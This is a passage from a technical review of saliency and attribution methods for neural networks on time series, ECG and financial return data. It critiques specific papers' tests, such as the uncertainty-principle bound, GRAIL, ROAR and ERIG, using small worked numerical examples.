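If a model uses both a brief event and a rhythm, neither a time-domain map nor a frequency-domain map is enough on its own. *On the Necessity of Multi-Domain Explanation* (Rezaei, Halev and Liu, 2025) proposes a test for this case. The test uses a wrapper from *Explanation Space* (Rezaei and Liu, 2024) that puts the inverse Fourier transform in front of a trained model.

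Their test uses the uncertainty principle, which says that a signal and its Fourier transform can't both be concentrated in a few places. If a signal of length N has N_t non-zero values and its transform has N_f, then N_t·N_f is at least N. Few attribution scores are exactly zero, so Rezaei and colleagues use a version that ignores small ones:

N_t·N_f ≥ N·(1 − ε_t − ε_f)².

Here N_t and N_f are the numbers of scores kept in the time and frequency maps, and ε_t and ε_f are the square roots of the fractions of the total squared score left out of each map. Suppose a series has 500 steps, ten time steps hold 99% of the squared score in the time map, and ten frequencies hold 99% in the frequency map. Then both ε values are 0.1 and the bound is 320, but the product of N_t and N_f is 100. The two maps can't be Fourier transforms of each other, so Rezaei and colleagues conclude that they highlight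 different features and that a reader should see both. If the maps satisfy the bound, the test is inconclusive.

They applied the test to five kinds of network. These are the shares of series for which Integrated Gradients violated the bound:

| Data | Fully connected | ResNet | InceptionTime | TCN | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity demand | 58% | 95% | 84% | 39% | 48% |
| Air temperature | 1% | 45% | 21% | 32% | 0% |
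| Share price | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| ECG | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% | 3% |

The first three tasks are forecasts, and the last is to distinguish newborns from adults. Violations of the bound were common in some forecasting models, but they depended heavily on the network. LIME maps violated the bound almost everywhere because LIME forces them to be sparse. In an example on artificial data, averaging 100 LIME maps removed the violation.

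The plain gradient never violated the bound, for any network or data set. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the frequencies is the Fourier transform of the gradient with respect to the time steps, apart from details that don't affect the size of the scores. The two maps are therefore a Fourier pair, and the bound has to hold. This is a simpler explanation than the one Rezaei and colleagues suspect, which is that the plain gradient has no reference input. Because the maps are a Fourier pair, a frequency map of the plain gradient also contains no information that the signed time map lacks, although it may be far easier to read.

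A violation is also weaker evidence than it seems that a model uses two separate features. For example, a forecaster might repeat the last price in a 500-day window where the price stays close to 100. With a reference of zero, Integrated Gradients gives the last day the entire score. In the frequency domain, it gives nearly all of the score to frequency zero, because the window's average makes up almost all of the last price. Both maps have a single peak, which violates the bound, even though the model uses only the last price and no periodic pattern. Subtracting the average from each window before training would remove this cause of violations and show how many remain.

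### Trends and other hidden properties

Schröder and colleagues studied the problem more generally in two 2023 papers, *Post-hoc Saliency Methods Fail to Capture Latent Feature Importance in Time Series* and *What about the Latent Space?*. They simulated series in which the class depended either on a pattern at particular time steps or on a hidden property, such as the dominant frequency or the trend. The first paper tested Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, KernelSHAP and LIME on LSTMs and convolutional networks, using both ordinary and saliency-guided training. The second added a TCN and an LSTM with input-cell attention.

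They concluded that none of the existing methods they knew of could highlight a hidden property that decides the class, though Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT might be able to if redesigned. Methods that score time steps fail partly by definition, because no set of such scores can specify a frequency. The finding is therefore stronger evidence that the format is limited than that the scores are inaccurate.

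A trend illustrates the difference. A model that measures the slope of a 50-step series can multiply each value by its distance from the middle of the series and add up the products:

f = Σ (t − 25.5)·x_t.

The gradient map is a straight ramp from −24.5 to 24.5. It is smooth, it is the same for every series, and it describes the model completely. But anyone who looks only at the size of the scores will think that the model uses the beginning and end of the series and ignores the middle. The map is hard to interpret even though it isn't noisy in any of the usual senses. A layer that separated the slope from the rest of the series would help, and the method of Vielhaben and colleagues allows one because it accepts any invertible linear transformation. A Fourier layer wouldn't help much, because a ramp spreads over many frequencies.

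### Effects that run through another time step

*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (preprint, July 2026) argues that a score for each cell can't distinguish direct effects from effects that run through another time step. It calls an explanation faithful if thresholding its scores gives the right dependency graph. In this graph, an input has an arrow to the forecast only if it adds information about the forecast when all the other inputs are known. The paper derives the requirements that a score must depend only on how the model behaves on realistic data and must be zero for an input without an arrow.

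The proof uses models with two time steps. In the first scenario, the second value follows the first with some noise, x₂ = δx₁ + ε, and the paper compares

f₁ = βx₂ and f₂ = βx₂ + γx₁.

Only f₂ uses x₁ directly, but a method that considers x₁ alone and measures how the expected forecast changes with it gives x₁ a score in both models. With δ = β = 1 and γ = −2, the expected forecast is x₁ for f₁ and −x₁ for f₂. The effects are the same size, so no threshold on that size can distinguish the models.

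In the second scenario x₂ equals δx₁ exactly, and a third model is

f₃ = βx₂ + γ(x₂ − δx₁).

The bracket is zero for all real data, so f₃ always gives the same forecast as f₁. The gradient for x₁ is nevertheless −γδ. The paper computed the score of x₁ under all three models. A correct method should give zero for f₁ and f₃ and more than zero for f₂:

| Method | f₁ | f₂ | f₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient, SmoothGrad | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
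| Integrated Gradients | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| FIT, WinIT | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Dynamask | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

FIT and WinIT replace a removed value with a plausible one from a generative model. Dynamask learns which values it can blur without changing the prediction. These methods avoid the false score under f₃ but miss all or nearly all of the real effect under f₂.

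The results don't support the paper's broader claim. Gradients separated f₁ from f₂ because a partial derivative holds the other inputs fixed and so measures only the direct effect. KernelSHAP also separated them, although the paper presents a theorem that SHAP gives x₁ a non-zero score in a model like f₁. The theorem holds for versions of SHAP that fill in missing inputs from their correlation with the other inputs, but not for versions that replace x₁ independently, since f₁ ignores x₁ and replacing it never changes the output.

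The paper is also inconsistent about whether the format causes the problem. Its abstract says that using one number per cell isn't the problem, but a later section says that a single number can't record which other inputs an effect depends on. As a remedy, the paper proposes a table with one number for each input cell and each forecast variable, but computing the ordinary gradient separately for each forecast variable already gives a table of that shape. The dependency graph also has no arrows between inputs, so even a perfect graph would leave out how an earlier step acts through a later one.

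The criterion itself fails in the second scenario. When x₂ equals δx₁ exactly, each input adds nothing once the other is known. By the paper's definition, neither input has an arrow, so the correct explanation of f₁ would be that the forecast does not depend on either one.

That leaves the false score under f₃, which has the same cause as the unconstrained slopes in the DNA models of Majdandzic and colleagues. This could be a real source of scatter in time series, where neighbouring values are often almost equal. Suppose a model has learned x₂ + 5(x₂ − x₁). On a slowly changing series, its output is almost the same as that of a model that uses x₂ alone, but its gradient is (−5, 6). Keeping only the part of the gradient that points along realistic changes, in which both values move together, would give (0.5, 0.5). The three models in the paper are too simple to show how often trained networks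 behave like this. Nobody seems to have applied such a correction to the planted-signal benchmark of Ismail and colleagues, whose autoregressive series would suit it.

### Scoring named regions

*GRAIL* (Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues, 2026) scores regions of the signal instead of single time steps. For an ECG, these are the regions that cardiologists already use: the P wave, the QRS complex (the sharp spike) and the T wave. GRAIL describes each region by a few features, such as its level, trend and peak. To remove a feature, it draws a typical value and generates a new version of the region that fits the rest of the signal. It then adds the features back in many random orders, keeping each region's features together, and averages the change in the output that each feature causes. An extra term for whatever the features can't describe makes the scores add up exactly.

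Patient data such as age can receive scores on the same scale as the ECG signal. In a model that detects thickening of the heart muscle, age had an average score of 1.66, compared with 1.54 for the highest-scoring ECG region, so a map of the ECG alone would have left out the input with the highest average score.

Menadjiev and colleagues measured faithfulness as the rank correlation between the parts' scores and the change in the output when they removed each part. To remove parts, they used both generated replacements like GRAIL's and cruder ones that leave the signal less realistic.

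| Method | ECG, generated replacement | ECG, crude replacement | Artificial series, generated replacement | Artificial series, crude replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAIL, known regions | 0.828 | 0.374 | 0.872 | −0.184 |
| GRAIL, regions found automatically | 0.496 | 0.191 | 0.774 | −0.086 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.662 | 0.478 | −0.227 | 0.491 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.518 | 0.426 | −0.288 | 0.568 |

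GRAIL clearly outperformed the other methods when the test removed parts of the series the way GRAIL does, but fell behind otherwise. On the artificial series, changing what replaced the removed parts completely reversed the ranking. The paper says that GRAIL still does better on real data under the other methods' own test, but its ECG results don't support this. Much of GRAIL's advantage also depends on a cardiologist's annotations, since on the ECG data GRAIL with automatic regions did slightly worse than Integrated Gradients even when parts were removed GRAIL's way. Menadjiev and colleagues found that their generator's estimates of its uncertainty are inaccurate, and they have not yet tested whether the explanations help doctors.

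### Lining up the reference

A rhythm also complicates methods that need a reference input. Getnet, Tasissa and Dargie (2026), in *Shift-Invariant Feature Attribution in the Application of Wireless Electrocardiograms*, point out that a heart in a normal state never produces a flat line of zeros, so they use the patient's resting ECG as the reference for Integrated Gradients. But the resting ECG and the ECG being explained may start at different points in the heartbeat, and this mismatch produces scores unrelated to the patient's condition.

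The model that measures the power of one frequency is a clear example. When the input is the cosine and the reference is the same wave shifted by a quarter of a cycle, the model's output is 625 for both, so there is no difference to explain. Integrated Gradients still gives step t a score of 25·cos(2ωt). These scores add up to zero, but the largest are as large as the largest scores with an all-zero reference. If the two waves are lined up first, every score is zero.

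Getnet and colleagues align the recordings by trying every shift of the resting ECG within one heartbeat. For each shift, they multiply the resting ECG by the target at each time step and add up the products. They choose the shift with the largest sum in absolute value. They tried the method on a network that infers physical exertion from a wearable ECG, and found the highest scores in the P and T waves.

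That result could partly reflect the alignment. The QRS spike is the largest part of a heartbeat, so the alignment mainly matches it to the spike in the reference. Integrated Gradients multiplies by the difference from the reference, so the spike scores low if its height and shape have changed little. The P and T waves move relative to the spike when the heart beats faster, and no single shift can line up all three. Computing the scores after rescaling the resting ECG in time to match the target's heart rate would show whether the P and T waves still score highest.

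## Financial models: noise that comes from the data

Training data can scatter the saliency map of a model that forecasts daily returns, even if the model's gradient never fluctuates, none of its units saturate and every pattern it uses lies at a single time step. Most movement in market prices is unpredictable, so a model trained on a few years of returns also fits chance patterns, and its gradient correctly includes them.

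### One real effect among ten lags

Suppose an analyst forecasts tomorrow's return from the last ten daily returns, or lags, with a linear model. The lags are uncorrelated, each has a variance of 1, and only one of them has any effect:

tomorrow's return = 0.05·x₃ + noise with a variance of 1.

The analyst fits ten coefficients by least squares to 1,000 days, about four years of trading. These coefficients are the gradient map. Each has a standard error (the typical size of its chance error) of 1/√1000, or about 0.032. The nine useless lags therefore get coefficients scattered around zero, and the largest of the nine is typically about 0.056 in absolute value, larger than the real effect. The real lag has the largest absolute coefficient in only about 41% of such samples.

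A significance test doesn't help much. At the usual 5% level, a coefficient has to exceed 0.062 to count as significant. The test finds the real lag 35% of the time and accepts at least one of the nine useless lags 37% of the time.

The map still describes the model accurately and is misleading only for a reader who wants to know about the market. Most remedies for noisy maps leave this problem as it was:

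| Remedy | Effect on the ten-lag map | Error it corrects |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | None, because the gradient is the same at every input | Rapid changes in the gradient between nearby inputs |
| Integrated Gradients | Multiplies each coefficient by the lag's distance from its reference | Saturation |
| Averaging over retrained models | None, because least squares has a single solution | Random differences between training runs |
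| Shrinking all coefficients equally | Lower scores in the same order | Forecasts that are too extreme |
| Ten times as many days | Lowers the standard error to 0.010 and the largest false score to about 0.018 | Chance patterns in the sample |

Refitting the model to random resamples of the same 1,000 days doesn't remove the error either. The resampled coefficients centre on the original ones, which contain the error, but their spread shows how large the error probably is.

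A model's forecasts can improve while its map stays as misleading as before. Always forecasting zero gives an extra squared error of 0.0025 per day compared with a forecaster who knows the real effect. The fitted model's extra error is about 0.01, or 0.001 for each of its ten coefficients, so it does worse than forecasting zero. Multiplying all the coefficients by 0.2 reduces the extra error to 0.0020, which is slightly better than forecasting zero, but doesn't change the ranking of the lags.

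### Networks retrained on Bitcoin returns

Neural networks also differ randomly from one training run to the next, as Woerl and colleagues measured in image classifiers. *A Time Series Approach to Explainability for Neural Nets* (Wildi and Hadji Misheva, 2022) reports such differences even in a network with one hidden unit. The network was trained on y = x + noise from two random starts, and then with a different training program. The last row of the table gives the gradients implied by the published weights, for inputs scaled to between 0 and 1.

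| | First start | Second start | Other program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight into the hidden unit | 5.65 | −4.16 | 1.72 |
| Weight out of the hidden unit | 3.14 | −5.15 | 42.70 |
| Mean squared error | 0.899 | 0.894 | 0.890 |
| Gradient at the middle of the input range | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

The weights have almost nothing in common, but the gradients are similar. Wildi and Hadji Misheva therefore ignore the weights and describe a network by its derivatives on each day. If o_t is the output on day t and x_{i,t} is input i, they compute

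w_{i,t} = ∂o_t/∂x_{i,t} and b_t = o_t − (w_{1,t}·x_{1,t} + … + w_{n,t}·x_{n,t}).

The intercept b_t is the output minus the sum of each input times its derivative, so b_t and the n derivatives form a linear model that reproduces that day's output exactly. Wildi and Hadji Misheva call the table of these numbers *linear parameter data*. It has one row per day and n + 1 columns, regardless of the network's size.

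For a network with one hidden layer and sigmoid units throughout, the derivatives are

w_{i,t} = o_t(1 − o_t) · Σ_k v_k·a_k(1 − a_k)·W_{ik},

where a_k is the output of hidden unit k, W_{ik} is the weight from input i to that unit, and v_k is the weight from the unit to the output.

Wildi and Hadji Misheva's main example uses daily Bitcoin returns from April 2014 to June 2021. The network has 100 hidden units and 801 parameters, and it forecasts the next return from the last six. They trained it 100 times from different random starts on the data up to December 2017, then tested it on the rest by buying or selling according to the sign of each forecast. All 100 networks beat holding Bitcoin, but their profits varied widely. Results from the training period did not help identify the most profitable network. The networks' Sharpe ratios (average return divided by volatility) in the two periods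 had a correlation of −0.14.

The derivatives also differed between networks. But when Wildi and Hadji Misheva averaged them over all 100, each lag's derivative was nearly constant over time, and the six lags had nearly equal values. The average forecast was approximately

0.0015 + 0.065·(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅ + x₆).

If the last six returns add up to 10%, for example, the forecast is 0.8%. The average of 100 flexible networks was therefore close to a moving average with equal weights, a familiar rule of thumb. From a single network's map, a reader could easily have inferred a more complicated rule.

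Averaging removed the random effects of training but not the chance patterns in the data. All 100 networks learned from the same days, so they share whatever errors those days caused. If s is the typical size of the shared error and e is that of the random error from training, the average over M networks has a typical error of

√(s² + e²/M).

With s = 0.03 and e = 0.05, the error is 0.058 for one network and 0.030 for the average of 100. Training more networks would hardly reduce it further. Wildi and Hadji Misheva judge the relevance of a lag by dividing its average derivative by the spread across networks, and note that this differs from ordinary statistical significance.

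The equal weights may also come partly from the training. A linear regression on about 1,340 days of returns has a standard error of roughly 0.027 per coefficient, so even if all six lags had the same real effect, the largest and smallest coefficients would typically differ by about 0.07. The nearly equal weights suggest that something in the training suppressed these differences. Fitting a linear regression to the same six lags would show how much of the pattern comes from the Bitcoin market and how much from the networks.

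### Four methods on S&P 500 networks

Freeborough and van Zyl (2022), in *Investigating Explainability Methods in Recurrent Neural Network Architectures for Financial Time Series Data*, compared four attribution methods on a plain recurrent network, an LSTM and a GRU (a simpler relative of the LSTM). Freeborough (2022) gives a fuller account in a dissertation with almost the same title. The networks forecast the closing level of the S&P 500 seven days ahead from a 92-day window of six variables: the opening, highest, lowest, closing and adjusted closing prices, and the trading volume. The data run from December 1984 to May 2021, with the last 200 days used as the test set.

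The four methods were:

- Integrated Gradients, with the average of the previous 91 values as the reference for each input
- ablation, which replaces one value with the average of earlier values and measures the change in the forecast
- "added noise", which raises all six variables on one day by 1%
- permutation, which replaces a variable's values with randomly chosen earlier ones, 300 times over

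The "added noise" method raises every value for a given day by exactly 1%, so it involves no randomness. The forecast changes by about 0.01 times the sum of gradient times input for that day. The method is therefore closely related to the gradient methods, even though it only runs the network forwards.

Ablation, Integrated Gradients and the 1% change all gave the highest scores to the last few days of the window. Ablation, Integrated Gradients and permutation all ranked volume the least important variable. In the permutation test, volume accounted for 1.7% to 4.7% of the error, depending on the network, and each of the five prices for 14% to 24%.

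The differences among the five prices mean little. For a stock index, the adjusted close is normally the same as the close, because there are no dividends or splits to adjust for. A network that receives the same number twice can divide its weight between the two copies in any way without changing its forecasts, much like the DNA models with unconstrained slopes. In one of the networks, the adjusted close had a score of 24.1% and the close had 19.8%. Inputs that are similar but not identical cause a milder form of the problem. If two of the lags in the linear example had a correlation of 0.99, the standard error of their coefficients would rise from 0.032 to 0.22, and the errors in the two coefficients would tend to have opposite signs.

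Freeborough also interprets the maps as evidence of how each network works, and some of these readings have simpler explanations. In the plain recurrent network, positive and negative scores alternated and became smaller further back in time. Freeborough concludes that the network was adjusting its forecasts at random. But a single unit with negative feedback, such as

h_t = −0.8·h_{t−1} + x_t,

has gradients of 1, −0.8, 0.64 and −0.51 for the latest four inputs, which is the same kind of pattern.

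In the GRU, the first few days of the window scored higher than the days after them. Freeborough suggests that the state of the market at the start of a financial quarter is a useful predictor. But the window moves forward by one day with each forecast, so its first day is rarely the start of a quarter. The network also begins every window with an empty memory, which could make it respond unusually to the first inputs.

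It is unclear how much the networks had learned about the market. The dissertation gives their test errors as 1.81 to 1.83 without a unit. If these are percentages, predicting no change in price would probably do almost as well, since an index with a daily volatility of 1% moves by about 2.1% on average over seven days. If they follow the formula in the dissertation, which has a maximum of 2, the forecasts were very poor. Either way, the maps are better evidence of how the networks process a window than of what drives the S&P 500.

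### Reference inputs for market data

Freeborough chose the average of the previous 91 values as a reference because it should contain no new information apart from the trend. Those values have a mean age of 46 days, so the reference is a smoothed and delayed copy of the series. Integrated Gradients then explains the difference between the network's forecasts for the original series and for this copy. Slow movements appear in both the series and the copy, so a network that relied mainly on them would have low scores throughout.

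The best reference depends on the form of the data. Zero is well within the range of the training data for returns but far outside it for prices. If the inputs are each stock's ranks against the others in the same month, as in many studies of stock returns, the middle rank is a natural reference. The scores then explain how a stock differs from a typical one.

Some variables have no neutral value because their normal level changes with the state of the market. Suppose a model forecasts tomorrow's volatility as 0.8 times today's, and today's volatility is 2%. Today's volatility scores +0.8 if the reference is a calm period at 1%, and −1.6 if it is a crisis at 4%. Expected Gradients would average over both references and give −0.4, which describes neither comparison. A risk manager who wants to know why the forecast rose since last week should use last week's data as the reference.

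### Averaged gradients in asset pricing

Freeborough found maps of single predictions "too noisy" and averaged the results over many predictions instead. Researchers in asset pricing, who study why some stocks earn higher returns than others, usually average too, because they want to know which variables matter in general. *Deep Learning in Asset Pricing* (2019) trains networks on monthly returns of about 10,000 US stocks and ranks the inputs by their average absolute gradient. Horel and Giesecke (2019), in *Significance Tests for Neural Networks*, average the squared gradient of a network f over n observations:

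λ_j = (1/n) · Σ (∂f/∂x_j)².

Averages can be stable even when single maps are nearly useless. Suppose the gradient for one input is 0.05 on average but varies between observations with a standard deviation of 0.5. A single map then has the wrong sign 46% of the time. If the variation is independent, the average over 10,000 observations has a standard error of 0.005.

This calculation applies to signed gradients. Averaging absolute or squared gradients keeps the fluctuations in the score, as it does in SmoothGrad. In the example, the average absolute gradient is about 0.40, and it would be almost the same if the input had no average effect. A good reason to accept this drawback is that signed averages miss effects that change direction. If the output is x² and x is evenly spread between −1 and 1, the average gradient is zero even though x completely determines the output.

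Averaging over observations also does not remove the effect of chance patterns in the training data, because every observation passes through the same fitted model. In the ten-lag example, the gradient is the same on all 1,000 days, so the average squared gradient is 0.0031 for a useless lag with a coefficient of 0.056, and 0.0025 for the real lag if its coefficient is estimated exactly.

Horel and Giesecke's significance test addresses this by asking how large λ_j could become by chance if the input had no effect. They derive the answer for very large samples and approximate it in two ways. In a simulation, they generated 100,000 observations from

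Y = 8 + X₁² + X₂X₃ + cos(X₄) + exp(X₅X₆) + 0.1·X₇ + noise,

and included an eighth input with no effect. They repeated this for 250 data sets. The test always detected the seven real inputs. With an approximation based on a Fourier series, it also accepted the useless input in 35% of the data sets, compared with the intended 5%. With an approximation based on randomly generated networks, it never did. An ordinary linear test reliably detected only X₇, the one input with a linear effect.

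Market data are much harder to test than the simulated data. In the simulation, even the weakest real effect was about six times as large as the noise, whereas in the ten-lag example the noise is 20 times as large as the effect. The theory also assumes a network with one hidden layer and independent observations. Stocks rise and fall together, so 10,000 stocks in one month contain far less information than 10,000 independent observations would. Horel and Giesecke themselves applied the test to house prices in a Californian county, where 64 of the 68 variables were significant.

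*Permutation-based Hypothesis Testing for Neural Networks* (2023) uses permutations of the data, instead of large-sample theory, to estimate how large a gradient statistic becomes by chance. Its applications are medical. For daily returns, shuffling single days would destroy the clustering of calm and turbulent periods, so an analyst would have to shuffle blocks of consecutive days.

In *Interpretable Machine Learning Modelling for Asset Pricing*, Kapetanios and Kempf (2022) extend Fama–MacBeth regression to non-linear models by using a network's partial derivatives. Fama–MacBeth regression fits a separate regression across stocks in each month and averages the monthly coefficients. The variation between months gives a standard error that allows for stocks moving together within a month. Kapetanios and Kempf also penalise large derivatives during training. In the ten-lag model, such a penalty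 would shrink every coefficient by the same factor, so it could improve the forecasts but not the ranking.

### Too many inputs and too few months

*Deep Learning in Asset Pricing* shows how much useless inputs can hurt a model. The data set contains 46 characteristics of each company and 178 economic time series, and the training period is 1967 to 1986. When the models received all 178 series directly, their Sharpe ratios on later data collapsed, despite safeguards against overfitting. Three of the four models did better with no economic series at all. The fourth, the paper's own, did best when an LSTM first condensed the series into a few summary variables.

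Having many stocks helps little here, because an economic series has the same value for every stock in a given month. Twenty years of monthly data contain only 240 values of each series. A linear regression of the market's return on 178 series of random numbers would typically explain about 74% of the return's variation over 240 months. The regression's gradient map would contain many large scores, all of them spurious.

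An easy check is to add a few columns of random numbers to the inputs. If a real variable scores no higher than the best random column, its score is no evidence that it is important. Horel and Giesecke add such columns for a related purpose, to set the scale of their test.

Agreement between different kinds of model also provides some reassurance. Gu, Kelly and Xiu (2020), in *Empirical Asset Pricing via Machine Learning*, compared linear methods, decision trees and neural networks, and found that recent price trends, liquidity and volatility were the dominant signals in all of them. Decision trees have no useful gradients, so the agreement can't be an artefact of differentiation. But all the models were trained on the same historical data, so they could have learned the same chance patterns.

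An average also depends on which stocks it covers. Jo and Kim (2026), in *Rethinking Variable Importance in Machine Learning*, tested which company characteristics add value to portfolios outside the training data. They found that very small companies distort the results and that some predictors lower returns, while signals of liquidity and risk matter most. Very small companies can distort gradient averages too. Suppose a characteristic has a gradient of 0.10 for very small companies and zero for all others. If small companies make up 60% of the stocks but 3% of the market's value, the average gradient is 0.06 when stocks are weighted equally and 0.003 when they are weighted by market value. A large investor needs the second figure because it can hardly trade the smallest stocks.

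### Markets that change

More data reduce chance errors only if the old data still describe the market, and 10,000 trading days cover about 40 years. If a lag has an effect of 0.05 for the first 500 days and −0.05 for the next 500, a model fitted to all 1,000 days will show almost no effect. Fitting each half separately gives two coefficients that differ by 0.10 on average, but the standard error of the difference is 0.063, so a complete reversal can easily go undetected in four years of data.

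Wildi and Hadji Misheva use their daily derivatives to look for changes in the market. After they averaged the derivatives over the 100 Bitcoin networks, the values for the six lags still rose and fell slightly, almost in unison, with correlations of about 0.98. They suspect that changes in the market itself cause this common movement.

Another possible cause is that all six derivatives contain the factor o_t(1 − o_t), which depends only on the day's forecast, so they would move together to some extent on any data. Because the networks' weights stayed fixed after December 2017, a later change in the derivatives can show that the recent returns were unusual, but not that the relation between past and future returns had changed.

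Unusual inputs may still be a useful warning. Wildi and Hadji Misheva tested a rule that sells Bitcoin whenever the derivative for the sixth lag falls into the lowest seventh of its values over the past 100 days. The average return on the day after a signal was −0.51%, compared with 0.14% over all days. The test period contains roughly 180 signals. If Bitcoin's daily volatility is about 4%, the average return after a signal has a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points, so the gap is about two standard errors. This is suggestive at best, because the rule has several adjustable settings, although the paper reports similar results with other settings.

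The results for the S&P 500 were less favourable. Networks trained on its returns from 2010 to 2018 again resembled a simple linear rule, but they didn't consistently beat holding the index afterwards. Wildi and Hadji Misheva also trained networks on prices instead of returns, but could not interpret the way the derivatives drifted over time. They point out that sigmoid units can saturate when a series has a strong trend. The index kept rising after 2018, beyond the levels on which the networks had trained, so the drift may only reflect this saturation.

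## Whether a cleaner map is a truer one

Most of the remedies described so far make saliency maps cleaner. A cleaner map should also describe the network better if the noise is an error of the method, but cleaning removes information if the noise comes from the network itself. The map can look the same in both cases, so researchers need a test that doesn't depend on its appearance. They usually use a masking test, but it has a serious flaw, and people disagree about how to fix it.

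### What masking does to a network

A sharp drop in accuracy after masking the highest-scoring inputs may mean that the saliency map found the inputs the network relies on, but the masking itself could also cause the drop. A network trained only on intact photographs may fail on an image full of grey patches, whatever the patches cover.

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, and the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained from scratch on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53% using the remaining tenth of the pixels. More than four fifths of the original fall therefore came from testing the network on a kind of image it had not been trained on.

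ROAR (remove and retrain) tests saliency maps by retraining after masking. It computes a map for every training and test image, replaces the highest-scoring pixels with the average colour, trains five new networks on the masked training images, and measures their accuracy on the masked test images. A good map should lower accuracy more than a random ranking does.

Hooker and colleagues applied ROAR to 18 attribution methods and variants on three sets of photographs. The plain gradient, Integrated Gradients (IG) and Guided Backpropagation usually did worse than a random ranking, and never better. SmoothGrad also did worse than random, and often worse than a single plain gradient map, even though it averaged 15 maps. Only VarGrad and a version of SmoothGrad that squares the gradients before averaging did far better than random.

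The signs of the scores may explain part of the poor results. A ranking by signed scores puts pixels with strongly negative derivatives last, although the network is just as sensitive to them as to pixels with equally large positive derivatives. When Hooker and colleagues squared the scores of single maps, so that pixels were ranked by the size of their scores, the plain methods did slightly better than random. The gain was too small to explain the success of the squared average.

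### Why retraining answers a different question

ROAR tests a retrained network, which is different from the one the map describes. Suppose two inputs are exact copies and the original network uses only the first, so an accurate map scores them 1 and 0. After the first input is removed, a retrained network can use the second and be just as accurate. Because accuracy doesn't fall, ROAR doesn't count the map's score for the first input as correct. Masking that input without retraining would show the dependence. Neighbouring pixels are often nearly identical, as are neighbouring values in a time series. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest masking at several levels, since accuracy should fall sharply once the last copy is gone.

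Their own test on artificial data shows the difference between the two questions. Each example has 16 inputs,

x = a·z/10 + d·η + ε/10,

where the class depends only on whether z is positive. The vector a is non-zero for only four inputs, but the disturbance η enters all 16. Hooker and colleagues ranked the 12 inputs without signal first and called this the worst possible ranking. Without retraining, masking in that order soon lowered accuracy, which they counted as a failure of ordinary masking tests. With retraining, accuracy held until the test reached the four signal inputs.

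But the 12 inputs are distractors. The original model uses them to cancel η, so removing them damages it, and ordinary masking correctly measured that dependence. A retrained model can cancel η with the remaining inputs, so ROAR correctly indicated where the data contain the signal.

### Blurring a map improves its score

Song, Cha and Seo (2023) argue in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* that an operation using only a finished map, such as blurring, can't add information about the network. This follows from the data processing inequality. So if blurring improves a map's ROAR score, a better score doesn't necessarily mean a more informative map.

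A Gaussian blur improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, one for each combination of nine kinds of map, three sets of photographs and three levels of masking. A filter that replaces each value in the map with the largest one nearby improved the score in 74.

The shape of the holes explains much of this. Song and colleagues removed half of each bird photograph without using the network to choose the pixels. Retrained networks reached 71.0% accuracy when the missing pixels were scattered at random, but only 28.2% when they formed a single randomly placed rectangle. A network can infer scattered missing pixels from their neighbours, but a solid hole removes those neighbours too. Removing pixels according to a clean map leaves more solid holes, so the map can score better even if it gives no more information about the network.

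Across the unblurred maps, the roughness of the mask accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in retrained accuracy. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had reported a hint of the same effect when smoothing one method's maps brought its ROAR result level with those of the two best methods.

Retraining can also give an accurate map a poor score. If the map marks a bird exactly, removing the marked pixels leaves a bird-shaped hole, and the new network can recognise the species from the outline. Rong and colleagues proposed a variant called ROAD to reduce such leaks of information. Song and colleagues found that smoothing still helped in 76 and 78 of the 81 comparisons using ROAD.

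The success of VarGrad and squared SmoothGrad is hard to interpret because, in Hooker and colleagues' examples, the masks from both methods removed whole objects. A fair control would move each mask to a random place in the image without changing its shape, then retrain. If the original masks lowered accuracy much more than the moved ones, the maps would have highlighted informative pixels. Even then, the result would be evidence about the photographs more than about the original network.

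Another approach replaces the masked values with realistic ones, so that the original network can be tested without retraining. *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this for time series with a method called TimeX++. It trains a second network to fill in the series around the values the explanation keeps, and penalizes results unlike the training data. However, it also trains this network to preserve the classifier's original answer, so the filled-in values could supply some of the evidence for that answer. TimeX++ also penalizes fragmented masks, which makes its explanations smoother by design, so a smooth map is not evidence that the classifier relies on long, unbroken stretches of the series.

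### Entropy-regularised Integrated Gradients

*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* provides a more direct test, because its method, ERIG, has a setting that controls how clean the map is. Like IDGI, it divides each change in the output along the path among the inputs. With gradient g, the share of input i is

wᵢ = exp(gᵢ²/τ) / [exp(g₁²/τ) + exp(g₂²/τ) + … + exp(g_N²/τ)].

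ERIG divides the weight as evenly as possible while giving inputs with large gradients at least a chosen amount. For a gradient of (2, 1, 0), IDGI's shares are 0.80, 0.20 and 0. ERIG's are 0.61, 0.23 and 0.16 with τ = 3, and close to a third each with τ = 100. As τ grows, every ERIG map approaches a uniform grey, which has no noise and hardly changes with the input, but does not show which inputs matter.

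The paper varied τ, which sets the amount of smoothing, from 0.001 to 1,000 on three networks. The measure of cleanliness kept improving as τ rose, but results on masking tests and the match with object outlines improved only until τ was about 3, and then got worse. Because only the amount of smoothing changed, this is good evidence that more smoothing can make a map cleaner but less faithful.

Comparisons between methods for ResNet101 on ImageNet show the same split. The insertion test adds pixels in order of their scores. Instability is the relative change in the map divided by the relative change in the input, taking the largest value over 50 small random changes.

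| Method | Insertion test (higher is better) | Overlap with the object (higher is better) | Instability (lower is better) | Cleanliness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 0.183 | 0.129 | 102.3 | 10.1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.395 | 0.078 | 30.3 | 6.6 |
| IDGI | 0.492 | 0.021 | 18.7 | 9.4 |
| ERIG | 0.489 | 0.162 | 1.1 | 16.8 |

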